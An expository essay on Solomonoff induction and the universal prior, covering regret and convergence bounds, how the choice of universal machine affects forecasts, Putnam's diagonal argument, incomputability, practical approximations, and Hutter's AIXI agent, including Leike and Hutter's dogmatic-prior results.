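This property is dominance. Whatever the data turn out to be, M gives them at least a fixed fraction of the probability that νᵢ gives them. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about total log loss:

loss of M on x ≤ loss of νᵢ on x + log₂(1/wᵢ)

M's extra loss relative to νᵢ is called regret. If νᵢ has weight 2^(−200), M's regret never exceeds 200 bits, no matter how many forecasts it makes. This bound holds for every possible sequence, so it requires no assumption about where the data come from.

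In the two-program toy example, M assigns a long run of 0s a probability of 1/8, so its total loss on that sequence is exactly 3 bits, the length of the program that prints it. Its total loss on ten 0s followed by 1s is 10 bits. Nearly 3 bits of each total come from the first forecast, because most random inputs to this machine print nothing. Normalization removes that part, reducing the totals to 0.01 and 7.0 bits.

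The bound also covers the forecasters of the earlier sections. Laplace's rule is easy to program, so M's total loss is never more than a modest number of bits above that of Laplace's rule. The loss of Laplace's rule, however, can exceed M's by any amount. On n black ravens in a row, its total loss is log₂(n + 1) bits, which is 6.7 bits after a hundred ravens and 19.9 bits after a million, and grows without limit. M's total loss on the same sequence never exceeds the length of a program that prints "black" forever.

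The guarantee is weak when data are scarce. Suppose the best predictor of some sequence takes 1,000 bits to describe, about 125 characters of plain text. Over a million forecasts, a regret of 1,000 bits averages a thousandth of a bit per forecast. Over a hundred forecasts, the bound is almost useless, because assigning a probability of one half every time would lose only 100 bits.

### How fast the forecasts converge

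Regret bounds imply bounds on errors if the data come from a hypothesis in the mixture. Suppose a deterministic 1,000-bit program prints the data. The corresponding hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty and has zero loss, so M loses at most 1,000 bits in total. M loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less. Someone who always bets on the bit to which M gives the higher probability will therefore lose at most 1,000 bets, however long the sequence is.

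Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 extends this to sources that involve chance. Let μ be a computable source, and let Sₙ be the expected squared difference between the probability of a 0 that M gives for the nth bit and the probability that μ gives. As Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi state it, the sum of these errors over an endless sequence satisfies

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

To see why, compare M with a forecaster who knows μ. If M's probability is off by d, its expected log loss is higher by at least (2/ln 2) · d², or about 2.9d² bits. Dominance limits all these extra losses together to K(μ) bits, so the squared errors cannot add up to more than K(μ) divided by 2/ln 2. (For the version of M built from random programs, one may have to add a constant to K(μ). Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound twice as large because they count the errors for both possible bits.)

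For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 347. This limits how often forecasts can be badly wrong:

| Size of the error in the probability | Expected number of such errors, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1,386 |
| 0.1 or more | 34,657 |
| 0.01 or more | 3,465,736 |

Over the first million forecasts, the mean squared error is at most 0.00035, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.019. The theorem limits the total squared error but does not determine when the errors occur, and Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that it gives no guarantee about any particular forecast.

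The bound on total error can also greatly overstate the errors still to come. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that repeatedly shows the same complicated image. If describing the image takes a million bits, the bound is very large. But after one complete copy has appeared, a very short program can produce the rest by repeating it. They cite a bound on future errors that depends on K(μ | x) plus the complexity of the number of observations, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for the source when the data so far are available as input.

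Rathmanner and Hutter connect this bound with Hume's problem. The bound does not require the future to resemble the past, because K(μ | x) remains large if the source is about to do something new and complicated. But a forecaster who doesn't know μ cannot calculate K(μ | x), so she cannot use the bound to tell whether her source is about to do this.

### The case for the universal prior

Advocates of the universal prior say that it reconciles Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest one. The prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more weight to simpler ones. Rathmanner and Hutter call it "completely objective" and think it arguably solves the problem of formalizing inductive inference.

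Carnap's formula gave every universal law about infinitely many things a probability of zero. The universal prior avoids this problem. It gives "All ravens are black" a positive starting probability because the law corresponds to short programs, so seeing enough black ravens can bring it close to certainty. In the two-program example, "0 for ever" already has a probability of 128/129 after ten bits.

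The probability of an exception after n black ravens is roughly proportional to 2^(−K(n)), because a program that makes a change at that point has to specify n. Round numbers have shorter descriptions, so an exception is more likely after 1,000,000 ravens than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this may seem absurd, but they argue that both probabilities are tiny and that simple numbers are more likely to be significant in a world full of structure.

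They also claim that the universal prior largely avoids the cube factory problem. Someone who describes a coin by √θ instead of θ needs only a short extra program to convert one into the other, so the weight of any particular value changes by at most a constant factor. But the three answers in the cube factory, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, differ by a factor of at most 4, which corresponds to two bits of program, so an invariance that ignores constants of that size doesn't determine which answer is right.

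Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, argues that essentially no other set of weights could give better bounds. If a short program computes a rival prior, then K(μ) exceeds minus the base-2 logarithm of the rival's weight for μ by at most a constant that depends on the length of that program. The rival's bound can therefore be better by at most that constant. A counting argument also shows that, for most sources, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. The comparison with rival priors becomes weaker as the constant grows, however, and Hutter considers 100 a reasonable size for such constants and "maybe even 2^30", about a billion.

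Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for simplicity explains why the universal prior predicts well. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the construction justifies Occam's razor because it starts by treating all inputs of the same length as equally likely. Of the 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, 128 begin with any given 3-bit program and only one is any given 10-bit program, so the shorter program gets 128 times the weight. But Sterkenburg points out that replacing the fair coin with a biased one would, with suitable universal machines, give exactly the same family of priors, even though a program's weight would no longer depend only on its length.

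The guarantees come from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have a positive weight. The weights cannot add up to more than one, so fewer than a thousand hypotheses can have weights above 1/1,000, and the prior has to favor some hypotheses over others. But dominance does not determine which ones it should favor.

The error bound also assumes that a computable source produces the data. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a very weak assumption, because every physical system we know of seems to follow rules that a computer could simulate, given random bits where chance is involved. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate whether nature is computable. The regret bound partly avoids the question, because M does almost as well as any computable predictor even if the source is not computable.

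### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI is an imagined agent that uses the universal prior to choose actions as well as to make forecasts. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and print the observations and rewards, and shorter programs again get more weight. AIXI discards the programs that contradict its history and uses the rest to calculate which action leads to the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose its later actions optimally. Like the universal prior, AIXI cannot be computed. Rathmanner and Hutter call it the most intelligent agent possible, according to a definition of intelligence that Hutter helped to write.

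*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two ways to interpret the probability that leaks from the universal prior when an agent such as AIXI uses it. The missing probability could be the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent would mean its death, and AIXI would then need a value for histories that stop. Alternatively, it could represent a failure to predict, in which case it might belong to any continuation and the agent would have a set of probability distributions instead of one. The paper identifies no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Sterkenburg also objects to the first interpretation, on the grounds that if a binary sequence can encode any prediction problem, it could also encode the end of the world.

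## How the choice of machine changes the universal prior

The forecast in the two-program example depended on the lengths of the two programs, and those lengths depend on the machine. Take a second machine on which "print ten 0s, then 1s for ever" needs 3 bits and "print 0 for ever" needs 10. Both programs print ten 0s, so ten 0s again have a probability of 129/1,024. But the program that switches to 1s now has 128 of the 129 parts, and the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

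(128/1,024) / (129/1,024) = 128/129

or about 99.2 per cent. The first machine gave 0.8 per cent after the same ten bits. Either program can be the shorter one on a universal machine, so there is a whole family of universal priors, one for each machine, and somebody has to choose among them.

### The invariance theorem

Advocates usually answer with the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal machines. U can imitate V, so there is some finite string of bits, a kind of translator, that makes U treat everything after it exactly as V would. If the translator is c bits long, putting it in front of any program for V gives a program for U. Therefore

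K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, for every string x

The number c is the translation constant. It depends on the two machines but not on x. The same reasoning applies to the universal prior, because a fraction 2^(−c) of all random inputs to U begin with the translator:

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x), for every string x

This is dominance again, between two universal priors, so a forecaster who uses U never has a total log loss more than c bits above that of a forecaster who uses V. The bound in the other direction has its own constant, which can be much larger or smaller than c.

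According to *Law without law* (2017), these inequalities are the usual reason algorithmic information theorists pick an arbitrary universal machine and define everything relative to it. Whether this is harmless depends on the question. Suppose the translation constant is 100 bits, which Hutter considers reasonable. Over a million observations, it adds at most 0.0001 bits to the average loss per forecast, a negligible amount. But it can change the probability of a given sequence by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

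Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices matters. If two machines are fixed first, the complexities per bit that they assign to a sequence converge as the sequence gets longer. But for a sequence fixed in advance, one can choose two machines whose complexities differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine will almost certainly give s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. This second machine is also universal, since a 1 in front of any program makes it imitate the ordinary one, but it gives s a probability of more than one half. The second machine needs only 1 bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary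 machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second.

The same trick works on the first toy machine. The modified machine outputs ten 0s and then 1s whenever its input begins with 0, and each of the two old programs now needs a 1 in front of it. This raises the probability of a 1 after ten 0s from 0.8 per cent to 89 per cent.

### What the theorem implies for the next forecast

A forecast is a ratio of two probabilities, and the choice of machine can affect both. Suppose that U needs a bits to imitate V, and V needs b bits to imitate U. Then M_U(x1) is at most 2^b × M_V(x1), while M_U(x) is at least 2^(−a) × M_V(x). Dividing the first by the second gives

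M_U(1 | x) ≤ 2^(a+b) × M_V(1 | x)

The odds of a 1 against a 0 can also differ by a factor of up to 2^(a+b). If both constants are 100 bits, that factor can be as large as 2^200, which is hardly a restriction. The toy machines reach the limit. Each gives every string at least 1/128 of the probability that the other gives it, so a and b are both 7. After ten 0s, the odds on a 1 are 1:128 on the first machine and 128:1 on the second, which differ by a factor of 2^14.

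This bound doesn't depend on the number of observations, so two machines' predictions can differ just as sharply after a million observations as after ten. But they can't do so repeatedly, because the gap between the machines' total losses stays within a or b bits. If the eleventh bit is a 0, the first toy machine loses 0.01 bits on it and the second loses 7.01. After that, both predict 0s forever.

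The theorem is therefore most useful to someone who makes many forecasts and soon learns how each turned out. It is of little use for a single question whose answer comes late, because all the loss it permits can occur on that one forecast.

### Convergence in the long run

A second reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. It relies on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem about people who agree on which events have zero probability. A weaker condition, absolute continuity, is enough. Every event with positive probability under the first distribution must also have positive probability under the second. The first distribution then gives probability 1 to the two distributions' forecasts converging, even about the distant future.

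Suppose a computable source μ produces the data. Every universal prior dominates μ, even after normalization, so it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. The predictions of two forecasters with different machines will then almost surely converge to μ's probabilities, and therefore to each other. "Almost surely" means on all sequences except a set with probability zero under μ.

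Sterkenburg cites a proof that for each pair of universal priors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. None of these sequences can be computable, because every universal prior's forecasts converge to the correct values on any computable sequence. Someone who believes that nature is computable, apart from chance, can ignore these exceptions.

It is harder to ignore that the theorem sets no deadline. For any n, one can build a universal machine that has a very short program for "n 0s, then 1s". However many green emeralds people have examined, some universal machine will therefore predict that the next one is blue, as Goodman's "grue" would have it. That machine will be corrected as soon as the next emerald turns out green, but by then another machine predicts a change one emerald later. The theorem fixes two machines and lets the data grow, whereas a forecaster has a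 fixed amount of data and still has to choose a machine. (Convergence is also a property of the universal priors themselves, and computable approximations to them need not share it.)

### How a bad machine can control AIXI

A forecaster sees what happens regardless of what it predicted, but an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this difference to show that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

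Their main construction can make AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour that a program can compute, such as "do nothing". It starts from an ordinary universal prior over environments, ξ, and adds one special environment, ν. As long as the agent obeys the rule, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. From the first time the agent breaks the rule, ν gives it a reward of zero for ever. The new prior is

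ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small number. Every environment still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is as much a universal prior as ξ was. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

If ε is 0.01, the odds are 100:1 in favour of ν, the environment with the threat. While the agent obeys, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds stay at 100:1. If total rewards run from 0 to 1, breaking the rule has an expected value of at most 0.0099. AIXI will therefore keep to the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even though disobeying once would show whether the threat was real.

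Suppose AIXI earns a reward for every bit it predicts correctly, but a dogmatic prior makes it follow the rule of predicting only every third bit correctly. It then gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. An AIXI that cares only about its next reward still learns to predict well, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

A second construction gives AIXI a prior that makes it indifferent between all actions, provided it has a fixed lifetime of m steps. The machine first reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. The scrambled actions are equally random whatever the agent does, so all its choices have the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program has more than m bits.

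These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. The claim relied on a measure of intelligence Hutter devised with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same machine as the measure, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses a different one. For some choices of the measure's machine, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

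AIXI is also Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any two policies, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second from the point where they first act differently. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM" (universal Turing machine).

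*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture. The construction pairs each environment with a much more probable one that behaves identically until the agent breaks the rule. The problem therefore also arises with priors other than the universal prior, and Leike and Hutter think it affects Bayesian agents quite generally.

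AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows. An agent that deliberately explores can do better, and one such design approaches the best achievable reward on average, whichever machine it uses. However, it must take actions it knows are likely to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap, because even the best policy earns little from there.

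### The search for a natural machine

Most people who look at Müller's million-bit machine will feel that it is rigged. If we could define what is wrong with it, we could exclude machines like it and keep the rest. A common proposal is to admit only machines that have short translators to and from some reference machine, so that nobody can hide a complicated hypothesis in a machine's design.

Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The test may also exclude little, since even their dogmatic prior could pass it. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs just 7 bits to imitate the ordinary one. In the other direction, the translator's length is that of a description of the ordinary machine, the rule and ε, plus a constant, so it can be fairly short if the rule is as simple as "do nothing".

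In an online discussion of the post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, one commenter notes that there are infinitely many cliques of languages in which short programs translate between any two members, so choosing a clique is as arbitrary as choosing a language. The commenter does not really doubt that a machine that looks simple to him is within "a few thousand bits" of the right one. That may be close enough to predict a long stream of data, but a difference of even 1,000 bits can change the probability of a single sequence by a factor of 2^1,000.

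Müller tried to derive naturalness from the machines themselves, on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. In his example, the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the bad one, whereas imitation in the other direction takes a single bit. After a machine reads a bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so feeding it random bits produces a random walk among universal machines. If the walk came to spend a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights. Averaging the universal priors by these weights would then give a prior that depended on no particular machine.

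He proved that no such pattern exists. There is an infinite chain of universal machines in which the i-th turns into the next after i random bits, unless all those bits are 0s. The probability of moving on is therefore 1 − 2^(−i), which quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters at the start of the chain has a probability of at least 28.9 per cent of following it forever without returning.

Some restricted sets of machines have stable weights. In one example, a particular string of bits turns every machine in the set into the same universal machine. But the weights depend on which string and which universal machine someone chooses.

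Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. A computable renaming of the strings makes each string stand for what another one used to describe. If we apply any such renaming to the outputs of every machine, we get a new set of machines that we have as much reason to call natural as the original ones. He argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity. The argument resembles Goodman's point about "green" and "grue", with strings in place of predicates.

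### Averaging over all machines

One could also refuse to choose and average over every universal machine. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weights, and one needs a prior over machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, calls this a hyperprior, H, and defines

P_H(x) = Σ H(Uᵢ) × M_Uᵢ(x), over all universal machines Uᵢ

His main theorem is that the priors obtained this way are exactly the original universal priors. The easy half is that every prior obtained this way is universal. A universal prior is a weighted average of hypotheses, and an average of such averages is also a weighted average of the same hypotheses.

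The other half is more surprising. Take any universal prior P and any average over machines, A. P gives positive weight to every semi-computable hypothesis, and A is one of them. One can therefore split off a small part δ of the weight that P gives to A and write

P = (1 − δ)P′ + δA

where P′ is another universal prior, hardly different from P. Since A gives some weight to every machine, this expresses P as an average over all machines in which one machine has nearly all the weight. Requiring that every machine count for something therefore excludes nothing, not even machines like Müller's bad one.

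In the toy example, a hyperprior that weights the two machines equally gives a probability of exactly one half for a 1 after ten 0s. With weights of 90 per cent on the first machine and 10 per cent on the second, the probability is 10.6 per cent. The weights now determine the forecast, just as the choice of machine did before, and Young acknowledges that his method depends on the hyperprior in the same way.

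Young's construction can also model learning from a collection of separate sequences, such as documents. If some machine in the hyperprior generates them, the total excess loss stays below −log₂ of that machine's weight, however many documents there are. He also observes that updating the hyperprior on a collection is equivalent to replacing the original machine with one that predicts the collection better.

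That equivalence supports Solomonoff's proposal to stop looking for a neutral machine and use the choice of machine to encode background knowledge. A physicist's machine might have short programs for the laws of physics because earlier evidence favoured them. This seems a sensible description of how scientists start on a new problem. But the proposal also makes the universal prior much more like the personal priors of Ramsey and de Finetti, which means abandoning Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that it is "completely objective". If the knowledge came from evidence, some earlier machine had to interpret that evidence. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* replies that real-world data soon outweigh "any reasonable prior", but this assumes one can already tell which priors are reasonable.

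### Simplicity and dominance

If no machine is privileged, it is less clear in what sense the universal prior favours simple hypotheses. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that any decreasing function of Kolmogorov complexity K would satisfy Occam's razor, so narrowing the choice of function also requires the probability axioms.

Sterkenburg bases an objection on generating programs with a biased coin. If the coin gives a 1 three times out of four, the program 111 has a probability of 42 per cent and 000 has 1.6 per cent, although both are 3 bits long. Yet the family of priors stays the same, and so do its guarantees, because their proofs use only dominance, not program length.

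A result by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which Young cites, strengthens the objection. They found a prior that dominates every semi-computable hypothesis although no universal machine produces it. It gives the first bit a probability of exactly one half for each value. A universal machine cannot do that, because some of its programs never print anything. The guarantees that follow from dominance hold for this prior too.

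Sterkenburg adds that every forecaster favours simplicity by some standard. A forecaster's probabilities define a code in which a sequence of probability p has a description of about −log₂ p bits, so the sequences she finds more probable have shorter descriptions. In the code of the person who expected a hundred black ravens and then white ones, a change after a hundred ravens is simple.

The best answer open to the advocates is a theorem that Levin proved in 1974, a tighter version of the link between probability and program length. For programs that print a string and then stop, as Müller states it,

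K_U(x) = −log₂ P_U(x) + a constant

where P_U(x) is the probability that U prints exactly x when fed random bits. A string with no short program therefore cannot have a high probability, and a string with a short program cannot have a very low one, however one chooses to write the prior. This holds on every universal machine. The preference for short programs is thus a real property of these priors, and nobody can remove it by describing them differently.

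Under the theorem, what counts as "short" still depends on the machine. The theorem may also give less support for preferring simplicity in practice, because it concerns priors that nobody can compute. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the proof of Levin's upper bound on these probabilities fails for computable ones. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines systems in which some simple patterns are improbable. In one of them, predictions based on complexity were right only 63 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that Occam's razor remains valid in such settings but that the argument for it is "somewhat weakened".

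The advocates also need a reason to think that hypotheses with short programs on their machine are likely to be true. The regret bound gives only a conditional reason. It guarantees that a forecaster loses few bits if the source of the data has a short program on her machine, but not that the source has one. A forecaster who uses the second toy machine can also appeal to Occam's razor to justify expecting a 1 after ten 0s.

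## Why no computable agent can use the universal prior

Even if everyone agreed on a universal machine, nobody could use its universal prior, because no program can compute it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument that explains this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's proposal, as an objection to Carnap. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam held that no numerical definition of "degree of confirmation" could adequately reconstruct inductive reasoning. He argued that a general inductive method should eventually detect every pattern that a program can generate, and that it should be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He proved that no method meets both conditions.

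### Putnam's diagonal argument

A computable forecaster is a program that reads the bits so far and gives a probability that the next bit is a 1. For any such forecaster, we can generate a sequence in which it never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. At each step, we run the forecaster on the bits so far. If it gives a 1 a probability above one half, we make the next bit a 0. Otherwise, we make it a 1.

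Against Laplace's rule, the first four steps are:

| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability Laplace gave to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

The sequence continues as 10101010… for ever. Most people would see the pattern within a dozen bits, but Laplace's rule only counts 0s and 1s, so its forecasts approach one half. After 100 bits its total loss is 103 bits, slightly more than that of a forecaster who always predicts one half.

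The recipe works against every computable forecaster. The sequence is computable, because the recipe is itself a program that runs the forecaster and then picks the bit the forecaster finds no likelier than not. The forecaster never learns the sequence, because it never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. It loses at least 1 bit on every forecast, while someone who knows the recipe loses nothing. (If the forecaster's program gives probabilities only to within 0.01, the recipe can use those, and the correct bit still never gets more than 0.51.)

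Adding the missing pattern to the forecaster lets it learn the old sequence, but the recipe then produces a new one that it can't learn. Suppose the improved forecaster gives a weight of one half to Laplace's rule and one half to "the sequence is 101010…". Its first probability for a 1 is 3/4, so the recipe starts with a 0, which eliminates the new hypothesis. From then on the forecaster just follows Laplace's rule, and the full sequence is 01101010….

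The argument also shows that the universal prior M is incomputable. For each computable sequence, M gives every initial segment at least some fixed positive probability, say 2^(−200). A computable forecaster gives the first 201 bits of its own diagonal sequence a probability of at most 2^(−201). If M were computable, its diagonal sequence would be computable too, so M would have to give those 201 bits a probability of at least 2^(−200) and at most 2^(−201), which is impossible.

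Putnam's argument does not imply that computable forecasters will often fail, since natural events are not chosen to defeat anyone's forecasts. But people sometimes face opponents who do choose their moves that way. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who had a copy of her opponent's forecasting program could use Putnam's recipe to win every round.

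The argument also undermines a more modest defence of the universal prior. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. Sterkenburg sees a resemblance between this defence and the regret bound, which guarantees that M does almost as well as any computable forecaster on any data. But M is not computable, so if people can use only computable methods, they cannot use M.

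### Including programs that get stuck

Averaging all the computable forecasters, with a positive weight on each, defines a forecaster that learns every computable sequence. Putnam's argument implies that no program can compute this average, and Solomonoff noted in 1964 that it was incomputable. A program can easily list all programs, but some of them get stuck on certain inputs, and no program can list every computable forecaster without including some programs that get stuck. If one could, the average would be computable, and Putnam's method would then produce a computable sequence that the average fails to learn.

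Levin's framework includes programs that get stuck. A simpler example is a list of programs that each turn one whole number into another. Let g be the program that runs the nth program on the number n and adds 1 to the result. If every program on the list always gives an answer, g does too, but it differs from each of them, so the list must be incomplete. If programs may get stuck, g can be on the list. If g is number 7, then running it on the number 7 requires first running it on 7 again, so it runs for ever without giving an answer and there is no contradiction.

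For forecasting, this means replacing the computable probability distributions with the semi-computable semimeasures. A program can list all of these, and their weighted average, M, is itself one of them. Nobody can carry out Putnam's recipe against M, because that would require knowing whether M's forecast is above one half.

### Estimates with no margin of error

Estimates of M(x) can only rise as more programs finish printing x. But the forecast that the next bit is 1 is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), so its estimates can rise or fall.

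Suppose that the first toy machine has two more slow programs. One takes 4 bits and prints ten 0s and then 1s. The other takes 2 bits and prints 0s forever. After a minute, only the two original programs have printed ten 0s, and the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is 1/129, or 0.8 per cent. After a day, the 4-bit program has also printed ten 0s, and the estimate rises to 65/193, or 34 per cent. After a year, the 2-bit program has done so too, and the estimate falls to 65/449, or 14 per cent, the correct value. The estimate was further from this value after a day than after a minute. On a universal machine, one can never be sure that no other slow program will eventually print the ten 0s and change the estimate again.

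A quantity like this is limit-computable, which means that some program's estimates converge to the right value, but nobody can tell when they are close. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* compares such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer.

Sterkenburg uses a variant of Putnam's argument to show that M's forecasts are not semi-computable. Suppose some program could estimate them from below. We could then feed M 1s until the estimate for another 1 passes one half, which must happen eventually because M learns the sequence of all 1s. Since the estimates never exceed the true value, M's forecast must also be above one half. We then add a 0, followed by more 1s until the estimate passes one half again, then another 0, and so on. This produces a computable sequence on which M's forecast favors the wrong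 symbol infinitely often. But M learns every computable sequence, so no such program can exist.

| Level | What a program can provide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value to any wanted precision | Laplace's rule |
| Semi-computable | Rising estimates with no known margin of error | M(x) |
| Limit-computable | Estimates that settle in the end but may first move either way | M's forecasts, with or without normalization |
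| Beyond limit-computable | No estimates that always settle on the value | AIXI's exact choices |

An ideal that no program can approach would be useless in practice, so *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proposes that any ideal for a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable. The universal prior meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI does not. They also showed that a version of AIXI can meet it if its expected reward only has to be within some small amount ε of the best possible. Roughly speaking, this version doesn't have to determine which of two almost equally good actions is better.

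Sterkenburg doubts that limit-computability makes an ideal attainable. A forecaster who has to answer today must decide when to stop calculating. If a program makes that decision, the forecaster as a whole is computable, and Putnam's recipe produces a sequence she fails to predict. If no program could make it, no computer could follow her method.

### What approximations give up

Anyone who wants forecasts from something like the universal prior has to leave out some hypotheses or give them too little weight. The most direct approach is to run every program up to a certain length for a limited time. Levin devised an efficient schedule for this. In phase i, each program of length L ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−L) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A program that needs t steps to print the data first succeeds in phase L + ⌈log₂ t⌉. For example, a 30-bit program that needs about a million steps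 succeeds in phase 50.

The first k phases take 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2 steps in total. At a billion steps per second, the first 20 phases take 0.04 seconds, the first 50 take three and a half years and the first 60 take more than 4,000 years. In practice, this kind of search therefore finds only very short programs. Even a 30-bit program is shorter than four characters of text.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, gives less weight to slow programs instead of imposing a time limit. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it along with a simpler variant of their own:

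S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time therefore costs it as much weight as adding one bit to its length. A 10-bit program that takes 2^20 steps has the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes 2^10. In Schmidhuber's original version, length counts double, so each extra bit divides a program's weight by four.

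The variant makes a strong assumption about the world, since it assigns a combined probability of at most one in a million to all the strings that no program can print within a million steps. If the assumption is right, the variant loses little compared with M. Suppose a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to print the first n bits of a sequence. M's total loss never exceeds 1,000 bits, and the variant's loss after a million bits is at most 1,000 + log₂(10^12), or about 1,040 bits.

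Filan and colleagues prove that the variant also learns random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, that is, time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. It is an open question whether Schmidhuber's version can do this.

Speed priors are computable but far from practical. Filan and colleagues' bound on the computing time for Schmidhuber's version roughly quadruples with each extra bit of data, so it exceeds 10^60 steps for 100 bits. Their bound for the variant grows even faster. They also use Putnam's argument to show that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, its diagonal sequence would also be computable in polynomial time, and the prior would have to learn it. A forecaster that learns every sequence computable within some limit must exceed that limit.

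In 1989, Vladimir Vovk proposed a method that runs in polynomial time. Its user has to decide in advance how long the programs it considers may run, and the method can fail on sources that take longer.

Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, is fast enough for everyday use because it excludes most programs. It covers only rules in which the chance of a 1 depends on the last D bits or fewer. One rule might use only the last bit, while another might use earlier bits too when the last bit is 0. With D = 5, there are 458,330 ways to choose which earlier bits matter. The method averages them all, with more weight on simpler ones, and estimates the chances in each case with Jeffreys's rule. Because the rules share most of their calculations, each new bit requires updating only six sets of counts.

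Context-tree weighting quickly learns the alternating sequence that defeats Laplace's rule, since each bit determines the next. But suppose the data are the binary numbers written in order, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, without the commas. A short program prints this sequence, so M learns it quickly. But in the long run a 0 follows any given block of D bits as often as a 1 does, so the probability that context-tree weighting assigns to a 0 stays close to one half.

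In 2011, Joel Veness and others built an approximation of AIXI that used context-tree weighting and learned several small games, including a simplified Pac-Man. This shows that a heavily restricted approximation can be useful, although its success depends on the games having patterns that this method can capture. Other researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the universal prior.

### Neth's dilemma

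Advocates of the universal prior answer the objection about the choice of machine by saying that all universal priors converge in the long run. They answer the objection about incomputability by saying that people can use approximations. Sven Neth argued in 2023 that they cannot give both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

The convergence theorem requires priors to be absolutely continuous with respect to one another, and universal priors are, because each dominates the others. But every computable approximation assigns probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, such as its own diagonal sequence. Two approximations can assign zero to different sequences, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

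For example, suppose Ann uses context-tree weighting, and Bob gives a weight of one half to Ann's method and one half to a program that prints the binary numbers in order. If the data are that program's output, Bob will soon be almost certain of each next bit, while Ann's forecasts will stay close to one half forever. Ann gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can change.

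Disagreements like this can grow as evidence comes in. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one person's prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to another's, the first person must give positive probability to the two of them polarizing, which means that the difference between their probabilities for some claims will approach 1. Bob begins with a probability of one half that the data will follow the binary numbers forever, and Ann begins with zero. If the data do follow that pattern, Bob's probability approaches 1 while Ann's stays at zero. Bob therefore starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that he and Ann will polarize.

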